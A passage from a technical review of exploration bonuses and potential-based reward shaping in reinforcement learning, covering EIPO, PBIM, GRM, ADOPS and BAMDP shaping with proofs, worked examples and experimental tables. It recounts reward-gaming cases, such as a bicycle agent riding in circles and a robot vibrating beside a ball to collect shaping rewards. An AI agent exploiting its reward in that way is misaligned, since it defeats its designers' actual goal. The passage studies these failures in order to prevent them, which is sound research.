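| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |

In *Elevator Action*, decaying the bonus recovered only about a quarter of the score lost to RND, while EIPO recovered all of it. In *Battle Zone*, decay did worse than a constant weight with the same rescaling. But EIPO lost the whole benefit of RND in *Gopher*, so Chen and colleagues overstate its reliability when they say that it consistently matches the better of the two simpler agents.

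Another comparison covered the 30 games where RND had done better than task reward alone, with scores measured relative to PPO without a bonus. EIPO had the highest mean, at 436 times the PPO score, but mostly because of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where PPO scored almost nothing. The median ratio was 1.22 for RND and 1.13 for EIPO. Choosing the games by RND's results favors RND, so the true difference in medians is probably smaller.

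EIPO's success suggests that no fixed schedule suits every game. In most games α rose during training, but in *Carnival* it fell near the end, and the score jumped at the same time. A linear decay would have reduced the bonus just when a larger one seemed to help.

EIPO's gains also depend on which bonus it uses. They were less consistent with the curiosity module than with RND under the same settings. In *Enduro*, where the same kind of bonus had ruined Rainbow's score, Chen and colleagues report that EIPO could not completely turn off the bonus's effect and its performance suffered.

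### Training a second policy for the task

A more direct remedy is to leave the bonus out of the final policy's reward. Schäfer and colleagues do this by training a second policy on task reward alone. Chen and colleagues adapted this approach to RND and added a penalty that keeps the exploring policy close to the task policy. Their version recovered most of the loss in *Elevator Action*, scoring 42,557, but scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Across all the games, it did no better relative to training on task reward alone than RND with rescaled rewards did. The penalty may have caused the zero, because staying close to a policy that has found no reward makes it harder to explore. In any case, the result shows that removing the bonus from a policy's objective is not enough if the data contain nothing for that policy to learn from.

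### Weights that differ from state to state

Recent work lets the bonus weight vary over training or between states. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to choose how the balance between bonus and task reward changes over training. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to choose a separate weight for each state. The network learns to give higher weights where a large bonus tends to precede a high task return, and a mild penalty keeps the weights near 1.

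The tests used the curiosity module on five grid tasks and compared adaptive weights with constant weights from 0.1 to 2. The adaptive weights gave strong or best results in four of the tasks, mainly because the agent learned faster and more steadily. They had no clear advantage in the fifth, a large empty room, where the agent almost never reached the goal early in training. With almost no task returns to correlate with the bonus, the weights stayed near their starting value. The method therefore helps least on tasks with very rare rewards, where designers most need a bonus.

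Correlation also doesn't show that exploring caused the return. States close to the goal precede high returns whether or not the agent explores there, so the network could raise the bonus where the agent has least left to discover. But in two of the tasks with doors, the weights eventually fell close to their lower limit.

That limit is 0.1, so the bonus never disappears. Nguyen and Nguyen also standardise the prediction errors within each batch of data and reward only those above the average. A uniform fall in the errors then cancels out, as it does with RND's rescaling over recent data, so the bonus persists even in a fully familiar world. It is very small, though, because they also multiply it by 0.001. If the errors are normally distributed, the average bonus before weighting is about 0.4 per step. At the lower limit and γ = 0.99, the discounted total over an unlimited future is only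 about 0.004. This is unlikely to reduce task reward much, but it could still decide between policies whose task values are almost equal.

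## Why does potential-based reward shaping leave the best policy unchanged?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight and in every MDP, whereas how small an exploration bonus's weight must be to do the same depends on the task. The extra reward is γφ(s') − φ(s), so the agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses it when it leaves. It therefore can't collect more extra reward overall by choosing one route over another.

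### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Forbes and colleagues recount a similar case in which a football-playing robot, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

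A loop of three states, A, B and C, shows how a potential prevents this. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 1 in B and 0 in A and C. The table compares a plain bonus for entering B with two potential-based rewards, one of which leaves out γ.

| Step | Bonus of 1 for entering B | φ(s') − φ(s) | γφ(s') − φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
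| Discounted total for one lap from A | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The agent collects the plain bonus on every lap, so circling forever is worth about 3.69. The version without γ still leaves a net gain of 0.1 per lap, because the deduction comes one step after the gain and discounting shrinks it to 0.9. Multiplying φ(s') by γ shrinks the gain to 0.9 as well. The agent still receives a positive reward for stepping into B, but the deduction now cancels it, so circling adds nothing to the return.

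### The proof

Ng, Harada and Russell prove in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding γφ(s') − φ(s) to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. (According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already established this in 1975.)

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards are

$$\big[\gamma\varphi(s_1)-\varphi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\varphi(s_2)-\varphi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\varphi(s_3)-\varphi(s_2)\big]+\dots=-\varphi(s_0)$$

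Over T steps, every potential except the first and last appears twice with the same power of γ, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. These pairs cancel, so the sum telescopes to γ^Tφ(s_T) − φ(s₀). The γ^Tφ(s_T) term goes to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

The cancellation happens on every possible path, so it also holds on average, however random the transitions are. If a subscript φ marks values under the shaped reward, then for every policy π

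$$V^{\pi}_{\varphi}(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\varphi(s),\qquad Q^{\pi}_{\varphi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\varphi(s)$$

Shaping subtracts an amount from each action's value that depends on the state but not on the action or the policy. So if one door is better than another by 0.3 before shaping, it is still better by 0.3 afterwards.

In the general loss bound, β multiplies the difference in bonus between two policies. With potential-based shaping that difference is zero, so the value of β has no effect. Multiplying the shaping reward by β gives another potential-based shaping reward, with potential βφ.

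Shaping also preserves the ranking of suboptimal policies, unlike the useless reward that Malegaonkar and colleagues designed. A policy within ε of optimal under either the original or the shaped reward is also within ε of optimal under the other.

### Is every other extra reward unsafe?

The theorem has a converse. If an extra reward is not potential-based, adding it makes a suboptimal policy look best in some MDP.

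To see why, consider an extra reward that depends only on the states before and after each step, and pick a state where the agent can stop and stay. Suppose that all routes from a given state to this resting place collected the same discounted total of extra reward. We could then define −φ(s) as the total from s, and the extra reward for each step would equal γφ(s') − φ(s). So if the extra reward does not have this form, at least two routes from the same state must collect different totals. We can now build a task in which these are the only two routes, and make the one with less extra reward slightly better for the task. The extra reward reverses the choice. (If the extra reward also depends on the action, two actions with the same result can play the part of the two routes.)

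In this argument, we can choose the task after seeing the extra reward. The course notes *Inverse RL* state that we must be free to choose any transitions. The argument therefore doesn't show that the extra reward does harm in a particular task.

Suppose an agent in A can go straight to C and stay there, or go through B and collect a bonus of 1 on the way. The bonus changes the best policy if going straight is worth 0.5 more in task reward, but not if it is worth 2 more. For a single known task, the exact condition from Skalse and colleagues allows many rewards that are not potential-based. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people sometimes take the converse to mean that every useful shaping reward must be potential-based.

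### When the episode ends

The proof let the number of steps grow without limit. If an episode stops after N steps, the last potential has nothing to cancel it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the result:

$$\text{shaped return}=\text{task return}+\gamma^{N}\varphi(s_N)-\varphi(s_0)$$

The term γ^Nφ(s_N) depends on where and when the episode ends, which the agent can influence.

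In Grześ's example, an agent in a state with a potential of 0 chooses between two terminal states. The first gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, or 900 and 109 when γ = 0.9. The agent wrongly chooses the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.101.

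Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends solves this, and the two choices are again worth 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but that leaves the term γ^(N−1)φ(s_(N−1)), which causes the same problem one step earlier.

Even with only one terminal state, a nonzero potential there can change the best policy, because it is multiplied by γ^N, which depends on how long the agent takes. A positive final potential favours finishing early, and a negative one favours delay. The constant bonus in the maze caused harm this way, because a bonus of c at every step is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, including the terminal state.

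The final state's potential must also be set to zero when a time limit ends the episode, and any state can be the last one. Grześ points out that such a state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue beyond it. However, some algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. Under the shaped reward, that estimate already contains −φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term, so setting the potential to zero would introduce an error.

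### Shaping as a choice of starting values

If shaping doesn't change which policy is best, it can only help by changing how the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a potential φ has the same effect in Q-learning as adding φ(s) to the initial Q-values in the table.

At each step, Q-learning changes an entry in proportion to the error in its current estimate. With shaping, this error is the left side of the following equation:

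$$r+\gamma\varphi(s')-\varphi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

$$=\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\varphi(s')\big]-\big[Q(s,a)+\varphi(s)\big]$$

The second line is the error of an agent that receives no shaping reward but whose table is higher by φ(s) in every state. If the two tables differ by φ at the start, they receive the same updates and always differ by φ. The two agents also act alike if they choose actions by comparing the values within a state, as they do when they pick the highest value or add randomness in the usual ways. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to other methods that learn from differences between successive estimates.

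The maze with twenty rooms shows how much the starting values can matter. Suppose the potential is the same in every room and zero once the attempt ends. The agent uses a learning rate of 1, starts with a table of zeros, always picks the door with the higher entry, and breaks ties at random.

| Potential in every room | Reward for a bad door | Reward for a good door before the exit | What happens |
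|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.01 | The agent tries each bad door at most once and gets out by attempt 21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The agent picks doors at random and gets out about once in a million attempts |
| −1 | 1 | 0.01 | The agent returns forever to the first bad door it tries |

With a potential of 1, the agent behaves as if every untried door were worth 1. Trying a bad door corrects this at once, so the agent moves on to doors it hasn't tried. Count-based methods rely on the same optimism. With a potential of −1, the agent treats untried doors as worth −1, so even a bad door is better than expected and the agent keeps choosing it. It never finds the exit unless it guesses all twenty doors correctly on its first attempt.

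The best policy is the same in all three rows, so the answer to question (a) is always yes. The answer to (b) is no in the last row because this learner almost never reaches that policy. Wiewiora writes more generally that initial values below the true ones can make learning time grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while optimistic initial values in a deterministic task keep the time to first reach the goal polynomial.

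A designer who knew V* could use it as the potential, which Ng and colleagues suggest as an ideal. In the maze, every good door would then earn exactly zero and the bad door in room 1 would earn −0.826, so a single step would be enough to tell them apart. A designer who knew V* would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can also help. In one experiment, the agent had to cross a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of −1 per step, and its moves went as intended 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves. Both this potential and half of it made learning much faster.

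The influence of a starting value fades as the agent learns. With a learning rate of 0.1, a value estimate's own starting value has a weight of only about 0.5% after 50 updates. The estimate can also inherit optimism from the estimates for later states, but that fades as the agent updates them. In UCB1, an action's bonus grows while the agent chooses other actions. A fixed potential doesn't grow this way, so it can't bring the agent back to an action that looked bad because of a few unlucky results.

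Potentials can also be combined with R-max, which assumes the best about every state-action pair it has seldom tried. Grześ recounts that Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008) required φ(s) to be at least V*(s) in every state to preserve this optimism. The agent can then use φ(s) as the upper limit on the value of any untried action in s, instead of the highest value possible anywhere in the task. Suppose a goal worth 1 is at least ten steps away from some room. The agent collects that reward on its tenth step at the earliest, so at γ = 0.99 the room is worth at most 0.99^9, or about 0.9135. A potential of 0.914 is high enough there, and an agent that already knows a route worth 0.95 has no reason to search that room. If the potential is too low, the agent may skip a room it should have searched.

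### Potentials that change during training

The theorem assumes a fixed potential, but a potential that reflects novelty has to change as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extend the guarantee to potentials that change with time, if the shaping reward is

$$\gamma\varphi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\varphi_t(s_t)$$

The agent must give up the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on entering it. The sum then telescopes to −φ₀(s₀) as before, as long as the potentials stay bounded and the final one is zero if the episode ends.

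Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the potential of B falls from 1 to 0.5 as the agent moves from A to B. If the designer uses the old potential for the arrival and the new one for the departure, the agent gains 0.9 on arriving and loses 0.5 on leaving, which discounts to 0.45, so it has a net gain of 0.45. If the designer uses 0.5 for both, the agent gains 0.45 and loses 0.45, so the two cancel.

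Devlin and Kudenko also prove that changing potentials are not equivalent to a choice of starting values. A problem that the theorem doesn't cover can therefore arise in the agent's table. Suppose an episode is one choice between x, worth 0.6, and y, worth 0.5. The potential of the starting state is 1 in the first episode and 0 afterwards. In any one episode, the potential lowers the values of both choices by the same amount, so x is always best.

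But a learner that always picks the highest entry, with a learning rate of 1 and a table of zeros, may try x first and record 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. In the second episode it tries y, because y's entry is still zero, records 0.5, and then picks y forever. The two entries contain different potentials, so comparing them no longer shows which action is better. Without shaping, a learner that tried x first would have stayed with x.

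Bahrpeyma cautions that if the potential depends only on time, the guarantee applies to an MDP whose state includes the time. If the potential depends on the learner's estimates or stored data, the state would have to include those too, and it is much less clear that ordinary convergence results would then apply.

### Can one convert any reward into this form?

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to turn an arbitrary extra reward b into a shaping reward by learning a suitable potential. Their potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the shaping reward is

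$$\gamma\varphi(s',a')-\varphi(s,a)$$

where a' is the agent's next action. The agent learns φ as if it were a value function for the reward −b. Once this has converged, φ(s, a) equals −b plus γφ(s', a') on average, so the shaping reward is on average b itself.

If the agent ends up training on r + b, and b changes which policy is best, the conversion can't have preserved the best policy. The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −φ(s, a), which depends on the action. This term is the discounted total of b that the agent expects after taking a in s, so an action that leads to more of b looks better by exactly the difference.

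Work from 2003 by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan on potentials of this kind had included a correction, which requires the agent to add φ(s, a) back to its estimates when it chooses an action. If the potential starts at zero, the first action of a run doesn't need the correction, but actions taken after the potential has changed do. This fits the refutation by Behboudian and colleagues. As Forbes and colleagues summarise it, the method preserves an optimal choice for the first action in a trajectory, but later actions may be suboptimal. Behboudian and colleagues proposed PIES as the replacement.

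### Deep training and the theorem's assumptions

A fixed potential causes no difficulty for a replay buffer, because the shaping reward for a stored transition never changes. A changing potential raises the question of which version to use when the agent trains on an old transition. Bahrpeyma distinguishes three ways of handling this:

- The agent can store the shaping reward it originally received. The rewards still cancel along the original path, but a training batch mixes transitions from many versions of the potential, so the values that the network has to learn keep shifting.
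- It can recompute both potentials with the current version. Every batch then follows the fixed-potential theorem, but the values shift again whenever the potential changes.
- It can recompute only the potential of the state it entered and keep the old one for the state it left. The sum no longer telescopes, and the theorem doesn't apply.

The loop shows how much damage the third method can do. If the potential of B has risen from 1 to 2 since the agent stored its transitions, the step into B now adds 1.8 to the reward and the step out still subtracts 1. The agent gains 0.9 on every lap, almost as much as with the plain bonus.

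Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at intervals and emptying the buffer each time, which wastes data. The review found no controlled experiment that compares these options. Methods that train only on fresh data avoid the choice, but their learning target still shifts as the potential changes.

Another difficulty arises when the designer uses the agent's own value network, or critic, as the potential. The critic is "bootstrapped", meaning it learns partly from its own estimates of later states. If it overestimates a state, the shaping reward for entering that state also rises, and the critic then trains on that reward. Researchers have analysed this feedback for agents that store values in a table, but Bahrpeyma notes that the results don't cover neural networks that learn from replayed data. A learned potential also won't be zero at the end of an episode unless the designer sets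 it to zero.

Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential measurably affects how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning. In a task that never ends, the constant should make no difference, since it lowers every action's value by the same amount, but the link with starting values suggests why it does. If γ is 0.99 and a step towards the goal raises the potential from 100 to 100.5, the shaping reward is −0.505, although the agent has made progress. Subtracting 100 from every potential changes the reward for that step to +0.495.

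The best action is the same in both cases, but a network whose estimates start near zero will learn differently. With the first potential, an action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent moves on to others. With the second, the first action that makes progress looks better than the untried ones, so the agent tends to repeat it. In episodic tasks, the same constant also changes the reward on the last step, because the final potential must stay at zero.

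Many agents also divide their rewards by a running estimate of their spread. Bahrpeyma treats this as a practical matter that changes the relative scale of the task reward and the shaping reward, not as a condition for the theorem. That is right if the divisor is fixed and the same for both, since dividing all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best. But if the divisor changes between two steps, the potentials no longer cancel. In the loop with φ(B) = 1, if the divisor doubles from 1 to 2 while the agent is in B, the agent gains 0.9 on entering and loses only 0.5 on leaving, which discounts to 0.45. This leaves a net gain of 0.45 that is unrelated to the task. The error is small when the divisor changes slowly, as it usually does late in training, but it can be large at the start, when the agent has seen few rewards and the estimate is still unstable.

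## Can a curiosity bonus be rewritten so that it leaves the best policy unchanged?

Designers can rewrite almost any exploration bonus so that it leaves the best policy unchanged, usually by adding the bonus to the reward and subtracting it later. Keeping the rewritten bonus useful is harder, because an agent that fully accounts for the later subtraction gains nothing by pursuing the bonus. The 2015 conversion failed because the term left over after the cancellation depended on the agent's action. Later methods ensure that the agent's next action can't affect the leftover term.

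### Taking the bonus back at the end

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a method called PBIM. Let b_t be the bonus at step t, already multiplied by β, in an episode with steps 0 to N − 1. The agent receives b_t as usual at every step except the last, where it receives this instead:

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\frac{b_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

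For each bonus, the agent later receives a penalty that is larger by exactly enough to offset the discounting in between, so the discounted total of all the bonuses and penalties is zero.

In the maze with the side chamber, a bonus of 0.03 made it worthwhile to visit the chamber before leaving room 20. Under PBIM, the agent still receives 0.03 for entering the chamber, but PBIM subtracts 0.03/0.99², or about 0.0306, when the agent goes through the exit two steps later. The detour is then worth 0.9801 and leaving at once is worth 1, as without a bonus. PBIM also subtracts the bonuses the agent received in earlier rooms, but the discounted value of that deduction is the same whether or not it takes the detour.

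The argument works at any point in an episode. Bonuses still to come cancel against their own repayments, so at step t the extra reward that remains is the repayment of what the agent has already collected:

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{t-1}\frac{b_n}{\gamma^{\,t-n}}$$

The next action can't change this amount as long as no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after earning it, which is the method's only assumption about the bonus. Counts, RND and the curiosity module satisfy this assumption because they depend only on what has already happened. Empowerment violates it by rewarding states where the agent's later actions have a large influence.

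The penalty that cancels the bonus at the end of an episode must offset discounting, so it grows with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a penalty of about 2.7 in an episode of 100 steps, 23,000 in one of 1,000 steps and 4 × 10¹⁹ in one of 4,500 steps. Discounted back to the first step, each penalty is worth exactly −1, but a neural network has to learn from the undiscounted value. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested PBIM with RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with episodes of up to 4,500 steps, and observed penalties of about this size. The agents settled almost immediately on standing still and never scored.

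Even a moderate deduction to cancel earlier bonuses can mislead an agent, because it arrives just as the agent reaches the goal. Suppose γ is 0.995 and the agent collects 0.6 in bonuses early in an episode. If it reaches a goal with a reward of 1 about 500 steps later, the deduction is about 7.4, so the total reward for that step is about −6.4. Waiting would make the deduction larger, but an agent that hasn't learned this may conclude that the goal is bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. The adjusted bonuses then average zero, and so does the final deduction.

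### Taking it back sooner

Forbes and colleagues later extended PBIM to a family of methods called Generalized Reward Matching, or GRM, in which the agent can repay a bonus at any later step, or in parts. The extra reward at step t is

$$b_t-\sum_{i=0}^{t}m_{t,i}\,\frac{b_i}{\gamma^{\,t-i}}$$

where m_{t,i} is the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and the agent can't repay a bonus before it receives it. The family is as general as potential-based shaping: any potential-based reward that meets their condition for leaving the best policy unchanged is also a GRM reward.

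In their experiments, the agent repays each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps. Once D steps have passed, the extra reward is

$$b_t-\frac{b_{t-D}}{\gamma^{D}}$$

On the last step, the method subtracts any bonuses it has not yet subtracted. With a delay of D = 0 the bonus disappears, and with D as long as the episode the method is PBIM. With D = 1 it is potential-based shaping in which the potential is the latest bonus divided by γ. The amount subtracted is larger than the original bonus, but only slightly when the delay is short. At γ = 0.99, it is 1% larger for D = 1 and 11% larger for D = 10.

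### The key and the door

Forbes and colleagues compared these methods on the small grid with the key and the door, using the count-based bonus that resets every episode. The agent sees at most the 7 by 7 tiles in front of it, and an episode lasts at most 640 steps. Each version trained for ten million steps. The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training.

| Extra reward | β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | β = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | β = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
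|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | never learned | never learned |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | never learned | never learned |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, average subtracted | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | never learned | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, average subtracted | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

The figures appear to come from one training run per version, with 16 parallel copies of the task, so small differences between the figures mean little.

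At β = 0.02, the agent with the plain bonus took 60.5 steps to reach the goal. With D = 1 and the average subtracted, it took 36.3, about as few as the agent without a bonus needed in the easiest setting. The agent without a bonus never learned to reach the goal at γ = 0.995, so the converted bonus still helped the agent learn, without the extra steps that the plain bonus caused.

PBIM has the same guarantee, but its agent took 51.8 steps even with the average subtracted. A shortest route still maximised the combined reward, so the answer to question (a) was yes, but the agent hadn't learned to take one after ten million training steps. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent is slow to learn that the bonus has no net value when the deduction that cancels it comes so much later.

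D = 1 has the opposite weakness. Without subtracting the average, an agent that steps onto two new tiles in a row at β = 0.02 gets 0.02 − 0.0201 = −0.0001 for the second one. This leaves it in nearly the same position as the agent without a bonus, which also never learned. Forbes and colleagues add that this small penalty is largest where the bonus is high, which pushes the agent away from unfamiliar areas. But the same version did learn at β = 0.025, so the failure at β = 0.02 may be partly due to chance.

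In the easiest setting, waiting next to the goal gave the agent no advantage even with the plain bonus, so the conversions had little to fix. The plain bonus cut the agent's learning time from 2.95 million steps to 1.46 million, and its final policy took only 1.4 more steps. Of the conversions, D = 10 without subtraction was the fastest, at about 1.0 million steps. D = 1 without subtraction took 5.4 million, which is slower than with no bonus.

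### An agent that does not track its debt

The amount PBIM deducts from the agent's reward depends on the route the agent has taken, not just on where it is. Suppose an agent in room A can go straight to room C or go through room B, where it collects a bonus of 0.03. Leaving C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. With PBIM, the direct route has a return of 0.99 and the detour has a return of 0.9801, so the direct route is better.

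If the agent uses Q-learning, its table has a single entry for leaving C. That entry averages visits with a deduction of 0.0306 and visits with no deduction, so its value e is between 0.969 and 1. The estimated value is then 0.03 + 0.9801e for the detour and 0.99e for the direct route. The detour's estimate is higher by at least 0.02 for any e in this range, so the agent keeps taking it, although the best policy under the combined reward is to go straight.

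With D = 1, the agent loses the bonus on the step out of B. Every agent in B has just collected the bonus, so the table's entry for leaving B includes the correct deduction, and Q-learning finds the direct route.

This may explain the results of another test by Forbes and colleagues, in which a Q-learning agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. The agent didn't need a bonus, and they gave it a strong one from RND to see whether it would be distracted. Among the versions with a bonus, only the two with D = 1 took the 13-step route consistently over ten runs. Forbes and colleagues stress the importance of subtracting the average, which did help PBIM and D = 10, but D = 1 succeeded without it. (In the task with the key and the door, the agent's network had a memory, so it could in principle keep track of its debt.)

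### Correcting only the harmful part

PBIM and GRM cancel every bonus, including harmless ones. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward would double every reward and leave the best policy unchanged, but GRM would still cancel it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* introduces ADOPS, which changes a bonus only where it would reverse the agent's preference for the task.

ADOPS needs two value estimates, or critics, one for the task and one for the bonus. Many agents that use RND already have both. Let V(s) and B(s) be the task reward and the bonus that the agent expects from state s under its current policy, and let Q(s, a) be the task reward it expects if it takes action a first. The method calculates how far the action falls short of the current policy on the combined reward:

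$$g=\big[V(s)+B(s)\big]-\big[Q(s,a)+b+\gamma B(s')\big]$$

If the action is worse for the task than the current policy (Q < V) but no worse on the combined reward, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is slightly worse on both. If the action is at least as good for the task (Q ≥ V) but worse on the combined reward, ADOPS raises the bonus until g is zero. Otherwise it leaves the bonus unchanged.

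Suppose the agent in room 20 of the maze has learned to leave at once, so V is 1. Entering the side chamber has a Q of 0.9801 and a bonus of 0.03, for a total of 1.0101, which makes the detour worth more than leaving. ADOPS lowers the bonus to just under 0.0199, so the total stays below 1 and leaving at once remains the better choice. PBIM would have taken back all 0.03. ADOPS also works in tasks that never end and with bonuses that depend on later actions.

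The proof that the converged policy is optimal for the task assumes that training ends in a "stable" policy. Suppose the agent currently takes action X, which is worth 1.0 for the task and has a bonus of 0.5. Action Y is worth 1.1 and has no bonus. ADOPS raises Y's bonus by 0.4, so both actions total 1.5. An agent that sticks with its current action in a tie would never switch to Y, although Y is better for the task. If it did switch, ADOPS would lower X's total to slightly below Y's, and the agent would have no reason to go back. The assumption rules out ending with X. It is mild for agents that choose actions partly at random, because an agent that sometimes takes each action already sees Y as better.

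The assumption that the critics are accurate is much stronger. If Y is better by 0.1 but the task critic is wrong by 0.2, ADOPS may treat Y as the worse action and lower its bonus, which enforces the critic's mistake.

Early in training, before an agent has found the exit of the maze, the task critic may value both doors in every room at zero, so it rates neither as worse for the task than the current policy. If the agent has learned from its bonuses to take the good door, ADOPS raises the bonus for the bad door until both are worth the same. Applied exactly, ADOPS would remove the bonuses' guidance when the agent needs it most. One variant, ADOPES, reduces this problem by starting with the unmodified bonus and phasing in the correction as the critics improve.

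### The comparison on *Montezuma's Revenge*

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* compares all these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, using PPO and RND. In single runs of GRM with different delays, shorter delays worked better, so the main comparison used D = 1. It also included PIES, whose bonus fades. Plain RND had 20 runs.

| Method | Runs | Final score compared with plain RND |
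|---|---|---|
| PBIM, either version | 1 each | never scored |
| GRM, D = 1, average subtracted | 10 | lower, p = 0.009 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 10 | lower, p = 0.031 |
| PIES | 20 | lower, p = 0.059 |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher, no p-value given |
| ADOPES | 20 | higher, p = 0.038 |
| ADOPES with half the bonus weight | 20 | higher, no p-value given |

All three versions of ADOPS scored higher than PIES, with p-values below 0.0001. The evidence that they improve on plain RND is weaker. The p-value of 0.038 is above the threshold of about 0.017 that a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require with three versions tested.

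These scores measure how much the agent earns within a training budget, which is question (c). We can't conclude from them that ADOPES left the best policy unchanged, because an agent can score higher for other reasons. For instance, the version with half the bonus weight learned faster than the others, which suggests that the usual RND weight is too high in this game.

### Potentials that remember all of training

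Lidayan and colleagues object that PBIM takes back too much. What an agent discovers in one episode is still useful in the next, so the reward for the discovery should not be cancelled when the episode ends. Their potentials depend on the whole history of training, h, and carry over between episodes. One example is the number of different squares the agent has ever visited. The extra reward is

$$\gamma\varphi(h_{t+1})-\varphi(h_t)$$

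They call this BAMDP shaping, after the Bayes-adaptive MDP, a model of learning whose state includes everything the agent has observed so far.

Over the agent's whole life, these rewards add up to −φ(h₀), which is the same for every way of learning. Adding them therefore can't change which learning algorithm earns the most task reward on average. Lidayan and colleagues tested this by training a network to play two-armed bandits with ten pulls per game, where one arm paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The network learned a good strategy sooner when the potential was the number of times it had pulled the first arm to pay out. When that number was added as a plain bonus instead, the network stayed with that arm even when it was the worse one.

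The best learning algorithm doesn't always end with a task-optimal policy, as the example of the caterpillar that stays on its weed shows. Lidayan and colleagues prove a separate theorem about the policy itself. If the potential is bounded and never decreases, then for any ε there is a point in training after which a policy that maximises the shaped return is within ε of optimal for the task.

In an episode of N steps that starts at time t, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

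$$\gamma^{N}\varphi(h_{t+N})-\varphi(h_t)$$

The potential φ(h_t) is fixed when the episode starts, so the agent can gain from the shaping only by raising the potential during the episode. At γ = 0.99 and N = 200, raising it by 1 adds about 0.13 to the return, whereas under PBIM it would add nothing. But the potential never falls and has an upper limit, so it must eventually level off. Once the agent's policy can raise it by less than ε, the policy that maximizes the shaped return can fall short of the best task return by at most ε.

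The theorem does not bound how long this takes, and it applies only to agents that follow a policy that maximises the shaped return. An agent that stops exploring early may not be following such a policy. Its potential has levelled off, but a policy it has never tried might still raise the potential and earn a higher shaped return.

### Episodes of different lengths

The proof also requires every episode to be the same length, which Lidayan and colleagues mention only in a remark in the appendix. If lengths vary, the final term γ^Nφ again gives the agent a reason to finish early when the potential is positive. If the potential has settled at 10 and γ is 0.99, the agent would gain about 4.7 from this term by finishing after 50 steps instead of 200, however long it had trained.

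Their solution is to act as if the episode continued to its maximum length with the potential frozen. On the last step, the agent receives all the shaping rewards that the missing steps would have given, so the final term is γ²⁰⁰φ no matter when the episode ends. Without this correction, the guarantee no longer holds in any task where the agent can finish early, which includes most tasks with a goal.

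### A hundred levers and a car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues first tried such a potential on a task with one state and 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, worth 10 per pull. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. Over 32 runs, a neural-network agent tried more levers on average with this potential than without it, and still learned to pull the right lever at every step. With a bonus for variety in the last ten pulls instead, the agent kept switching between the right lever and others. Pulling ten different levers in a row earned a bonus of about 23 per step (using natural logarithms), more than twice the reward for the right lever.

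In Mountain Car, a weak car gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the top of a hill, and it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. Lidayan and colleagues rewarded the car in three ways for its distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs each:

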